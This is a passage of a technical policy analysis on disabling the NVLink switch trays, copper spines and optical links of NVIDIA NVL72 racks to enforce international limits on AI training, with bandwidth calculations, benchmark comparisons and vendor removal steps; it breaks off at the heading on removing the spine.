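# Removing NVLink switches, copper spines and optical transceivers from installed AI server racks

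## How the chips in a rack are connected, and why anyone would disconnect them

The GB200 NVL72 and the GB300 NVL72 are server racks designed by the American chip company NVIDIA. In each rack, 72 AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), work as one machine. Switches and about 5,000 copper cables connect the GPUs within a rack, and optical links connect one rack to the next. These parts do little AI computing of their own, and technicians can remove most of them without harming the GPUs. A country or company that had promised to limit its AI training could remove these parts and keep the chips, giving up much of what the chips can do together. Inspectors could check that the parts were gone without reading any code.

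### Why AI work needs many GPUs

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. NVIDIA (2024) puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that year, at 38 billion petaflops, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A single chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 1,200 years to do this. Memory is also an obstacle, because the model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes each. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the model does not run at that precision even on a server with eight H100s, NVIDIA's leading GPU of the previous generation.

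Engineers split the training of a large AI model across many GPUs, usually in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the groups exchange their corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients. A full set of gradients is about as large as the model. In tensor parallelism, GPUs split the arithmetic within each layer, and at every layer each GPU must send its partial results to all the others before work can continue. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. GPUs do nothing useful while they wait for data, so the speed of the links determines how much of the chips' nominal computing power an operator gets.

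According to Scher and Thiergart's reading of the published figures, Meta split each copy of Llama 3.1 405B across 128 H100s for most of its training. It ran many copies in parallel. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 such chips.

Running a finished model, called inference, requires sending less data between groups of chips than training does. Questions and answers are short strings of text, far smaller than a set of gradients. Around ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, though Scher and Thiergart think that larger groups, perhaps of 128, serve users more efficiently. The idea of governing AI through its cables depends on this difference between training and inference.

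### Inside the rack

NVLink is NVIDIA's proprietary high-speed link between GPUs. According to NVIDIA, it connected at most eight GPUs, on a single board, at 900 GB/s per GPU before the NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs at 1.8 TB/s each. A fast network like this, confined to one server or rack, is called a scale-up network.

The user guide to the DGX GB200, NVIDIA's own-brand version of the rack, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays (NVIDIA, 2025). Both kinds are flat drawers that slide in from the front. A compute tray holds four GPUs and two general-purpose processors called Grace. A switch tray holds two NVSwitch chips, which route NVLink traffic so that any GPU can reach any other. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), presented for NVIDIA at the Hot Chips conference, shows the switch trays in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays above them and eight below. The copper spine, a set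 of four cable cartridges, runs up the back of the rack, and every compute tray and switch tray plugs into it when slid into place.

Suppose a GPU in the top tray has to send a result to a GPU in the bottom tray. The data leaves the first GPU over NVLink, crosses the tray to a connector at the back, and enters the spine. A cable in one of the spine's cartridges carries it to a switch tray. There, a single NVSwitch chip sends it out through the port that leads to the second GPU, back into the spine and down to the bottom tray.

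The switch chips can also add up partial results from many GPUs as the data passes through them, which shortens the exchanges that training relies on most. The switch trays also run the fabric software, which configures and monitors the NVLink network. An operator who removes all nine trays therefore removes both the routes and the software that manages them.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that NVIDIA uses copper here because it costs less than optical fibre and draws far less power, and because having all 72 GPUs in one rack keeps the distances short enough for it.

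### Whether the counts agree

Anyone certifying that certain parts have been removed from a rack needs to know how many it originally had, and NVIDIA's figures provide most of that information.

Each NVSwitch chip has 72 NVLink ports, so the 18 chips in a rack have 1,296, or 18 for each of the 72 GPUs. The bandwidth figures also give 18 links per GPU. NVIDIA rates a switch tray at 57.6 terabits per second in each direction, which is 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each of its 144 ports. Each link therefore carries 100 GB/s counting both directions, and 18 links carry the 1.8 TB/s quoted per GPU, which also counts both directions. The total for 72 GPUs is 129.6 TB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 130.

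The layout of each GPU's 18 links is less well documented. FiberMall, a vendor of optical equipment, says each GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips. Lenovo, which sells the GB300 version, nearly confirms this by stating in a product guide that the cartridges connect every GPU to every switch tray. The pattern also matches the port count, since each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU in the rack.

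Each NVLink lane runs at 200 gigabits per second, according to an NVIDIA talk quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300*. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second each way therefore needs two lanes in each direction. With one cable per lane, each link needs four cables, and the 1,296 links need 5,184. FiberMall gives the same total, and NVIDIA says "over 5,000". By the same arithmetic, each compute tray connects to 288 cables and each switch tray to 576. If the cables are divided equally among the four cartridges, each cartridge contains 1,296 cables.

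NVIDIA's 2024 article calls the cables active, meaning that they contain electronics to strengthen the signal, but its 2025 user guide repeatedly calls the cartridges passive. Passive is the safer reading because the guide is later and describes a shipping product. The distinction matters for judging how hard a replacement would be to make.

All 18 NVLink links of each GPU end at switch chips, so even two GPUs in the same tray exchange NVLink data through the spine. No compute tray depends on one particular switch tray, because each GPU has links to all nine. The switch chips have no spare ports for connecting to another rack, so the NVLink network ends at the rack. Lenovo accordingly lists the switch tray as "non-scalable", with no optical ports on its front. These counts apply to the one-rack version; NVIDIA has also described an arrangement that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks.

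### Between racks

Data going to another rack travels over a separate, slower network called the scale-out network. The GPU sends the data to a network card in the same compute tray, which passes it to an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that turns the electrical signal into light. A fibre carries the light to a second transceiver in a switch outside the rack. That switch forwards the data, directly or through other switches, to the destination rack, where it passes through a transceiver and a network card to reach the GPU.

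A GB200 compute tray has four network cards for this traffic, one per GPU, each rated at 400 gigabits per second. The GB300's cards run at up to 800. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, part of a reference design for GB300 clusters, lists 72 of these cards per rack, with 72 transceivers plugged into them, 72 more at the switch end, and 144 fibres in between. It also lists 18 BlueField-3 cards, which connect the rack to storage and management servers and take another 36 transceivers on the rack side. Removing the optical modules from one GB300 rack would therefore mean removing 108 transceivers. The GB200 user guide lists two BlueField-3 cards per compute tray instead of one, so the count differs between the two models and an inspector would have to know which model he was inspecting.

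NVIDIA's claim that NVLink is 36 times faster than 400-gigabit-per-second Ethernet counts both directions of NVLink but only one direction of Ethernet. In one direction, a GPU in a GB200 rack can send 900 GB/s over NVLink and 50 GB/s through its network card, a ratio of 18. In a GB300 rack with the faster cards, the ratio is 9. NVLink is still much faster, but removing only the spine would leave considerable scale-out network capacity at the front of the rack.

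Ordinary copper Ethernet cables make up a third, much slower set of connections. They run from the trays to two small switches in the rack, and administrators use them to start, stop and monitor the equipment.

### The links that stay

Removing the trays and cables does not remove every connection. Norton's diagram of the compute tray shows a link called NVLink-C2C between each Grace processor and its GPUs. Despite its name, this link does not use the spine or the switch trays. It is part of the compute board, so a technician cannot remove it like a cable. Lenovo's parts list for the GB300 lists the board, with one processor and two GPUs, as a single item, and each tray contains two of these boards.

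The same diagram shows a connection between the two processors in a tray, labeled "Clinks" and rated at about 150 GB/s. The processors sit on different boards, so the connection runs from board to board inside the tray.

| Link | What it joins | What it runs through | Can a technician take it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Every GPU to all 18 NVSwitch chips | Copper spine and switch trays | Yes |
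| Scale-out network | Compute trays to other racks | Network cards, transceivers, fibres, outside switches | Yes |
| Storage and management networks | Compute trays to storage and control servers | BlueField-3 cards, transceivers, fibres, Ethernet cables | Yes |
| Clinks | The two processors in a tray | The inside of the compute tray | Not without opening the tray |
| NVLink-C2C | A processor to its two GPUs | The compute board | No |

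Removing the spine and network connections therefore divides a rack into small computers. Each compute tray still has four working GPUs, which can communicate through the tray's CPUs, though much more slowly than over NVLink.

### Why anyone would do this

Proposals for international agreements on AI mostly work by controlling the hardware, because chips are physical objects that a few companies make and inspectors can count. The parties to an agreement that capped or banned large training runs would have to decide what to do with the millions of AI chips that already existed.

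Destroying the chips would rule out prohibited use, but it would also end every harmless use and waste hardware worth many billions of dollars. Few governments would accept that for an agreement they might later want to relax. Switching the machines off and checking that they stay off preserves the hardware but still ends all use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat this shutdown as the fallback wherever other checks leave doubt.

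At the other end, the chips could keep running under supervision. This is difficult because the parties do not trust one another and have secrets to protect. One way to check what a data centre has done is to re-run part of its declared work, but that requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Controls built into the chips could report or restrict their use, but these would come with new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the years needed to design hardware and replace the installed stock as an unsolved constraint.

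Limiting the connections is a middle option. The operator keeps the chips and can use them for smaller work. The inspector can check cables, trays and empty slots without seeing the model, the data or the code. O'Gara and colleagues single out fast communication between chips as a point of control because training the most advanced systems depends on it.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: keeping known chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden ones. Cutting the links between chips would help only with the first task, and racks that nobody declared would keep their links.

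### From export rules to pods

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, it used the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as a criterion. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think tank history of these rules, concludes that officials relied too heavily on this interconnect speed. Manufacturers could understate it or sell chips with a configurable speed that the buyer might raise afterwards, and developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* recounts that NVIDIA kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower products, which the Commerce Department judged to offer "nearly comparable" capability for training. The department widened the controls a year after introducing them.

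That failure concerned a number on a data sheet, and a missing cable is harder to misreport. But an operator could put a switch tray back in, much as a buyer could turn a configurable speed back up.

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation looked for technical features that might exempt a chip from export controls. One was the "fixed set", in which chips would communicate at high speed only within a preauthorised group, called a pod, and at low speed with everything else. This would limit how many chips can work together closely, rather than what one chip can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that NVLink already provides the fast connections within a pod, but that the enforced restriction on traffic outside it does not yet exist. Later, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling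 chips in fixed sets, and O'Gara and colleagues consider encrypted links that would cap the number of chips in a cluster.

A fixed set has to be built at the factory, but in November 2024 Scher and Thiergart, who credit Kulp and colleagues with the idea, proposed grouping chips already in use into pods, using the networking equipment around them. Each pod would have fast internal links and an outside connection with a physical switch. The switch would allow either normal speed or a very low speed (they suggest 1 megabit per second, as an illustration), which is enough for text but far too slow for gradients. Cameras and random inspections would confirm the switch's position, and a metal enclosure around each pod could block hidden radio links. Retrofitting requires inspectors to enter the data centre.

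The two authors concede that equipment that is easy to switch over makes the agreement easy to leave, and that a restriction meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent. Taking parts out of the rack and putting them beyond the operator's reach is one way to make it more permanent. How much more depends on the restoration time, which is how long the operator would need to return the rack to full connection after deciding to do so.

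Limits on connections have since become common in proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link) in five, more than any other control in their hardware-level group. Remote kill switches appear in four. The five proposals are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher is an author of two. The comparison also groups variants together, so it doesn't show which kind of restriction each proposal includes.

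That comparison has no category for removing parts from installed racks. Scher and Thiergart describe low-speed equipment and a switch, and leave the hardware inside the rack unchanged. The idea of limiting pods is well established, but no published proposal appears to name the removal of switch trays or copper spines as a way to do it, although one of the other seven might include it under a broader heading.

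Dividing chips into pods suits the NVL72 unusually well, because the rack has two natural pod sizes. Removing its optical links leaves a pod of 72 GPUs, and removing its spine and switch trays as well leaves 18 pods of four. Scher and Thiergart use 128 H100s as their example of a pod that can serve users but not train large models, and they mention pods of four chips as a way to prevent even running very large models. Those numbers do not carry over directly to the NVL72, because its GPUs are newer and faster than the H100, so 72 of them are not necessarily less powerful than 128 H100s.

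## What each removal takes away

An NVL72 can lose its switch trays, its optical transceivers, or both. Once the switch trays are out, the copper spine carries nothing, so removing the spine as well makes the rack harder to restore but doesn't slow it further. In every case, each GPU still calculates as fast as before. The operator loses the ability to combine the GPUs on one model, and the size of that loss depends on which network is removed and what the rack is used for.

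Expert parallelism is a fourth way of dividing the work, besides data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so at every layer the GPUs must send tokens to the right experts and collect the results.

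The table uses the links of a GB200 rack. A GB300's network cards are up to twice as fast.

| State of the rack | Data-parallel training with other racks | Splitting one model across GPUs (tensor and expert parallelism) | Serving large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Gradients cross in about 0.2 seconds | 72 GPUs, each sending 900 GB/s | Full speed |
| Switch trays out | Still about 0.2 seconds | Only through the network cards at 50 GB/s per GPU, or through a tray's processors | Slower, especially when each user expects fast answers |
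| Optics out | Impossible, or about 1.8 hours per exchange over a leftover port | Unchanged within the 72 GPUs | Nearly unchanged, if a slow link for text remains |
| Both out | Impossible, or as slow as above | Four GPUs, without NVLink | Only models that fit in one tray, at reduced speed |

### Exchanging gradients between racks

If several racks train Llama 3.1 405B together and each holds one copy of the model, each rack has to send out 810 GB of gradients after every step and take in an averaged set of the same size. The 72 network cards of a GB200 rack send 50 GB/s each, or 3,600 GB/s in total, so sending the gradients takes 0.225 seconds. Scher and Thiergart calculate that one step of Meta's training run took 6.2 seconds. The exchange would add less than 4 percent to a step even if the GPUs sat idle during it, and removing the switch trays does not change this.

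With the optics removed and only one ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second copper port left, transferring the same 810 GB takes 6,480 seconds, or 1.8 hours, and the GPUs are idle about 99.9 percent of the time.

Removing most of the optics, however, achieves very little. Sending the gradients over a 6.2-second step takes about 131 GB/s, which three of the 72 network cards can carry if NVLink brings the data to them. The storage network is also fast enough. Cisco's (2026) reference design for GB300 clusters connects each rack to the storage network through 36 ports at 400 gigabits per second, which at their rated speed would move the gradients in 0.45 seconds. An agreement that relies on removing optics has to cover all of them, including those that nominally serve storage.

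### How slow a leftover link must be

A rack that serves users needs some connection to the outside, so negotiators would have to decide how slow to make it. Scher and Thiergart estimated the bandwidth needed by pods of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B. Ordinary data-parallel training needs 131 GB/s in each direction. For serving, they started from Meta's published figure of about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs and scaled it up to 128. They allowed 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in the model's 128,000-token vocabulary. By this estimate, serving needs 85 KB/s, and training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

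Scher and Thiergart set the cap far below 131 GB/s because developers can train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, each group of GPUs trains alone for many steps before the groups average their changes. They cite tests in which DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model with 500 steps between exchanges, and did slightly worse on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 125 steps. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold while adapting an existing model. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a developer could combine such methods to send 100 times less data, 100 times less often. Training would then need 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, though they call this adjustment a large source of error. Their proposed cap of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) is about 100 times lower than that and leaves just enough bandwidth for serving models.

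The leftover copper port, at 1 gigabit per second, is far too slow for ordinary training, but it carries 125 MB/s, more than nine times what low-communication training would need. It therefore has to be removed or limited to a much lower speed.

An operator might also try to get around the cap with pipeline parallelism, in which the racks pass intermediate results to one another instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart considered an operator who claims to be serving users from 128 pods but has chained them together to train one very deep model. At 125 KB/s, each pod could pass 12.5 tokens per second to the next. Even if compression raised that a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

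The cap also slows honest operators. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A rack with empty optical ports has no fast connection to open, so its operator would have to load models through a slow port or from storage inside the rack.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the difference between training and serving on real machines. They used two servers, each with two A100s, an older NVIDIA GPU, and no NVLink. Within each server, the GPUs exchanged data at about 32 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a computer. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers. The four GPUs could still train models. They were used to further train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small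 mixture-of-experts model, with traffic between the servers averaging 2 to 3 GB/s. Serving text produced about 10 KB/s. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, peaking at about 700 KB/s.

The Llama training was then repeated with DiLoCo, which averaged the two servers' changes every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. It arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which the monitoring software easily distinguished from serving. If 1 MB/s had been enforced as a hard cap, the 100 GB would have taken more than a day to transfer. The paper concludes that, as of July 2026, training with current low-communication methods still looks different from serving, but that further advances may bring it below the limits. The paper tests only basic DiLoCo and names newer variants that may need less communication.

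Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their four-GPU experiment proves little. Their models were small, and their monitor ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its reports. False reports matter less for a rack whose fast ports are physically empty. But their doubts about reinforcement learning apply to any interconnect limit. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well. Most of the work is therefore inference, which needs little communication. They did not test whether interconnect limits would stop reinforcement learning.

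Serving also needs more bandwidth than it did in 2024, because GPUs now produce text faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, need 1.4 megabytes per second, assuming 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token. That is 11 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second. An NVL72 under that cap could not serve such a model at full speed unless the operator compressed the text, which Scher and Thiergart think could reduce each token to less than one bit. Without compression, a cap that allowed full-speed serving would be only about ten times lower than their estimate for low-communication training.

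### What an isolated rack can train on its own

Even completely isolating a rack does not limit what its 72 GPUs can train by themselves. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a cloud provider's guide, lists 2,500 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per GPU in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. The rack's total is therefore 180,000 teraflops, or 180 petaflops. These are dense ratings, which apply to ordinary training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that vendors' headline figures usually assume structured sparsity, a shortcut that roughly doubles them.

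GPUs never sustain their full rated speed in training. At 40 percent utilisation, which is plausible for a well-run job, the rack performs 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and takes 1.39 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 160 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations. One tray of four GPUs performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and takes 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. Both estimates assume that the equipment never stops, although Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, treat the unreliability of these racks as a real cost of training on them. The tray estimate also assumes that its four GPUs stay as busy without NVLink as with it.

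The figure of 10²⁴ comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³, and it requires monitoring above 10²². It is stricter than the other proposals that set a numerical limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list three, which set it at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

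| Training run | Operations | Isolated rack, 72 GPUs | Isolated tray, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 10²² | 1.6 days | 29 days |
| MIRI draft: limit on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 16 days | 9.5 months |
| MIRI draft: limit on any training run | 10²⁴ | 160 days | 8 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, as estimated in the MIRI draft | 3 × 10²⁴ | 16 months | 24 years |
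| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 17 years | 300 years |

Training in 8-bit precision would roughly halve these times. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* reports 2,030 teraflops per GPU for 8-bit training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GB300s. If every GPU sustained that rate, a whole rack would reach 10²⁴ operations in 79 days and a tray in just under four years. The MIRI draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full one, so the operator would finish sooner but would not be allowed any more operations.

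Memory also limits the size of the model a tray can train. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs must hold gradients and other working values alongside the model. The four GPUs in a GB200 tray have a total of 768 GB, enough for about 48 billion parameters. An operator could train a larger model by moving data in and out of the processors' memory, but training would be slower.

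Removing the optics would stop racks from working together on one job, but it would not enforce the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations, because a single rack could pass that limit in under half a year. The operator could also run a separate job of that size on every rack he owns. If he had to remove the switch trays as well, each compute tray would need years to reach 10²⁴ operations. This would do less to prevent further training of existing models, because a tray could pass the 10²³ limit on that training within a year.

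Removing every link would not free a rack from supervision under the draft either. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. By the ratings above, a Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, a tray as about 10 and a rack as about 182. A single tray would be under the threshold, but the draft adds together chips in the same place, whether or not they are connected.

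### Training without NVLink

Removing only the switch trays leaves racks able to exchange gradients quickly, but GPUs within a rack can no longer exchange partial results quickly. A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 405B indicates the size of the effect.

The model has 126 layers and passes each token from one layer to the next as 16,384 numbers, which take up 33 KB at 16 bits each. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs that share a layer combine their versions of these numbers twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

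- If eight GPUs share each layer, each GPU calculates for about 2.4 microseconds per token and layer, at the same 40 percent utilisation, and sends about 230 KB. NVLink moves that in about 0.25 microseconds. A 400-gigabit network card takes 4.6, so the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting.
- If two GPUs share each layer, each calculates for about 9.6 microseconds and sends 131 KB, which takes the network card 2.6 microseconds. Training slows by about a quarter, or less if the GPUs calculate while the data is moving.

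An operator could therefore adapt by splitting each layer between fewer GPUs and relying more on pipeline parallelism, which sends much less data. NVIDIA's recipe for training this model on 256 GB300s already splits each layer's arithmetic between only two GPUs and divides the layers among eight pipeline stages.

Published results also suggest that the rack-wide NVLink network matters less in training than its speed implies. NVIDIA reports that 512 GPUs in GB200 racks were 2.2 times as fast at training Llama 3.1 405B as 512 GPUs from the H100's generation. By DataCrunch's figures, the newer GPUs calculate about 2.5 times as fast, so the better chips could account for the whole gain. NVIDIA also trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 and then on 1,024 GPUs in GB300 racks. Each GPU kept 97 to 98.5 percent of its speed in the larger job, although that job had to spread over many more racks.

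NVLink was working inside every rack in all these runs, so they do not measure training without it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did train without it, but they used only small models and did not compare the speed with that of a machine that had NVLink.

### Serving without NVLink

A model answering a user produces one token at a time, and each token must pass through every layer before the next can start. In a model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose layers each hold 256 experts, every token involves about 120 exchanges between GPUs. During training, the GPUs work on thousands of tokens at once and can often process some while others are in transit. A server has less opportunity to do this when it must reply to each user quickly.

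The best available comparison is between the NVL72 and servers in which NVLink joins only eight GPUs. Those servers use the B200, a GPU of the same generation that performs about as well as the NVL72's GPUs. NVIDIA's *AI Training* lists a benchmark in which eight GPUs from a GB200 rack trained a recommendation model in 2.2 minutes and eight B200s took 2.3 minutes.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, served DeepSeek-R1 on the NVL72 and on B200 servers in May 2026. Its *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports that the NVL72's advantage depended heavily on how fast each user received text. At 25 tokens per second per user, the NVL72 produced 1.15 times as much text per GPU as the B200 servers. At 125, it produced 4.39 times as much, but at 250 it produced slightly less than they did. In the middle of the range, the NVL72 did best with the model's experts spread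 over as many as 32 GPUs. The B200 servers kept each group of experts within eight GPUs, because larger groups would have had to send traffic over a network 18 times slower than NVLink. At the slowest and fastest settings, both systems used groups of only four or eight GPUs, so the NVL72's larger NVLink network made little difference.

Results in NVIDIA's *AI Inference* are consistent with this. On DeepSeek-R1, an NVL72 with 72 GPUs produced 486,141 tokens per second, and a server with eight B200s produced 58,582. The smaller machine was slightly faster per GPU, at about 7,320 tokens per second compared with 6,750.

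Some published gaps are larger but harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports a 3.13-fold advantage for the NVL72 on a trillion-parameter model. But only the NVL72 read questions and wrote answers on separate GPUs, and its best result used a group of eight GPUs to write answers, which a B200 server could also have connected by NVLink. SemiAnalysis also measured 6,310 tokens per second per GPU on the NVL72 against 554 on H100s, at 54 tokens per second per user, but the NVL72's chips are a generation newer, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

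A rack without switch trays would do worse than a B200 server, because no two of its GPUs would have NVLink between them. No published benchmark appears to cover an NVL72 in that state, so how much worse is unknown. Operators seldom split layers over an ordinary network. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) says they normally keep tensor parallelism within the GPUs that NVLink joins, and add copies of the model to serve more users. But splitting over a network can work. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) joined two small desktop machines with 200-gigabit Ethernet, split models between them, and typically got 1.59 times the output of one machine. Rack GPUs are much faster than the chips in those desktops, so they would probably spend a larger share of their time waiting.

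The operator of a stripped rack would more likely put one whole copy of a model in each tray, if the tray had enough memory. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the GB200 rack, whose GPUs have 192 GB each, with the GB300 rack, whose GPUs have 288 GB each. With four GPUs each, a GB200 tray holds 768 GB and a GB300 tray 1,152 GB. Stored in 4-bit form, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 GB and would fit in either tray. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up about 800 GB and would fit only in the GB300 tray. Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave served DeepSeek-R1 on four GB300 GPUs, where it had previously needed 16 H100s. Those four GPUs had NVLink, so the test confirms that the model fits but doesn't show how fast a stripped tray would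 run it. Even a rack that has lost both networks could probably serve some of the largest openly available models, but more slowly and to fewer users.

Removing only the optical transceivers has very little effect on serving models. The largest NVL72 setup in SemiAnalysis' DeepSeek-R1 test used 44 GPUs, which fit in one rack, and only text has to leave the rack.

These results mostly support the idea that removing the optics hurts large training runs more than serving, while removing the switch trays hurts serving more. The evidence is strong for the optics but weaker for the switch trays, where it applies mainly to large mixture-of-experts models that must answer quickly. An operator willing to produce text slowly and in bulk might lose much less from losing the trays. An agreement meant to stop large training runs should not rely on removing the switch trays alone, because the racks could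 keep training together through their network cards.

### The H800 and partial removal

Developers have already trained a leading model on GPUs with reduced NVLink. Under the export rules of October 2022, NVIDIA sold two chips with slower NVLink in China, the A800 and the H800. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 GB/s, the rules' threshold, to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both kept their full speed in the arithmetic that AI uses.

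DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, according to the technical report it published in December 2024. NVLink joined the eight GPUs in each server, and a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network joined the servers, giving each GPU the same 50 GB/s that a GB200's network card provides. DeepSeek's engineers designed the training run around these links:

- They avoided tensor parallelism altogether and divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages.
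- They spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, but let each token travel to at most four of those servers.
- They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for handling communication, and timed the transfers to overlap with calculation.

The slower NVLink required extra engineering effort from DeepSeek and used up some computing power, but DeepSeek still trained a model close to the best of its day. Its experience does not show what would happen with no NVLink at all, because DeepSeek used the remaining 400 GB/s to pass tokens between GPUs in the same server.

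An operator could bring an NVL72 down to the same NVLink speed by removing seven of its nine switch trays. Each tray provides two of a GPU's 18 links, or 200 GB/s, so the remaining two would provide 400 GB/s. Every GPU could still reach the other 71. This is based only on arithmetic, and the fabric software might not run the rack with two trays.

If it did, the rack would lose little training speed. A Blackwell GPU calculates about 2.5 times as fast as an H800, so 400 GB/s is a tighter limit for it, but it could share work over NVLink with 71 other GPUs, compared with seven for the H800. In the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, with two GPUs sharing each layer, the exchanges would add about 7 percent to the training time. An isolated rack with two switch trays left could still reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months.

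## Taking out the switch trays and the copper spine

Manufacturers already plan for the removal of switch trays and cable cartridges, because either part can fail. Lenovo publishes step-by-step instructions for replacing both in the GB300 NVL72. A removal under an agreement could follow the same instructions without installing new parts. Technicians can remove the switch trays separately, but they have to empty the rack before removing the copper spine.

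### Removing a switch tray

A switch tray is heavy, contains coolant and has delicate connectors at the back, and most of the procedure deals with these problems. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* calls for a trained technician and the following equipment:

- a mechanical lift
- an air compressor, and a nitrogen cylinder with a regulator
- a pump, fresh coolant, two 5-litre containers and a spill kit
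- hose kits that connect the tray to the compressor, the cylinder and the containers
- covers for the NVLink connectors and caps for the coolant couplings
- a torque screwdriver, a Phillips bit, gloves and protective glasses

Lenovo's lifting caution shows two weight classes, 18 to 32 kg and 32 to 55 kg, but doesn't give the tray's weight, so a planner should assume that removing it takes two people and the lift.

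The steps below also draw on Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, which uses the same equipment and describes draining in more detail. Its pressures and times are for a compute tray, so technicians should confirm them before using them on a switch tray.

1. Finish or save all jobs on the rack, because removing one switch tray interrupts NVLink traffic everywhere. Power off the tray and unplug its power and external cables.
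2. Open the handles on both sides and slide the tray out until it stops. Never leave more than one tray extended, since the rack could tip over.
3. Press the latches on the rails, pull the tray free and place it on the lift.
4. Cover the NVLink connectors and cap the two coolant couplings, all of which are on the back of the tray. Then detach the inner rails from its sides.
5. Uncap the couplings. Attach a drain hose to the left one and the compressor to the right one, and blow the coolant out at 25 psi (1.7 bar) for about five minutes.
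6. Flush the tray with nitrogen for at least five seconds, then fill it with nitrogen to 25 psi.
7. Attach a tag with the date and time, the technician's name, the pressure and the type of coolant. Disconnect the hoses and put the caps back.

The nitrogen keeps air and moisture out of the cooling channels during storage. To return the tray to service under Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack*, the technician checks the pressure, releases the nitrogen, pumps in fresh coolant and reconnects the cables. A tray stored this way should therefore still work when it is reinstalled. This is useful if the parties later agree to relax the restriction, but it also helps an operator who gets the trays back without permission.

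### Removing the spine

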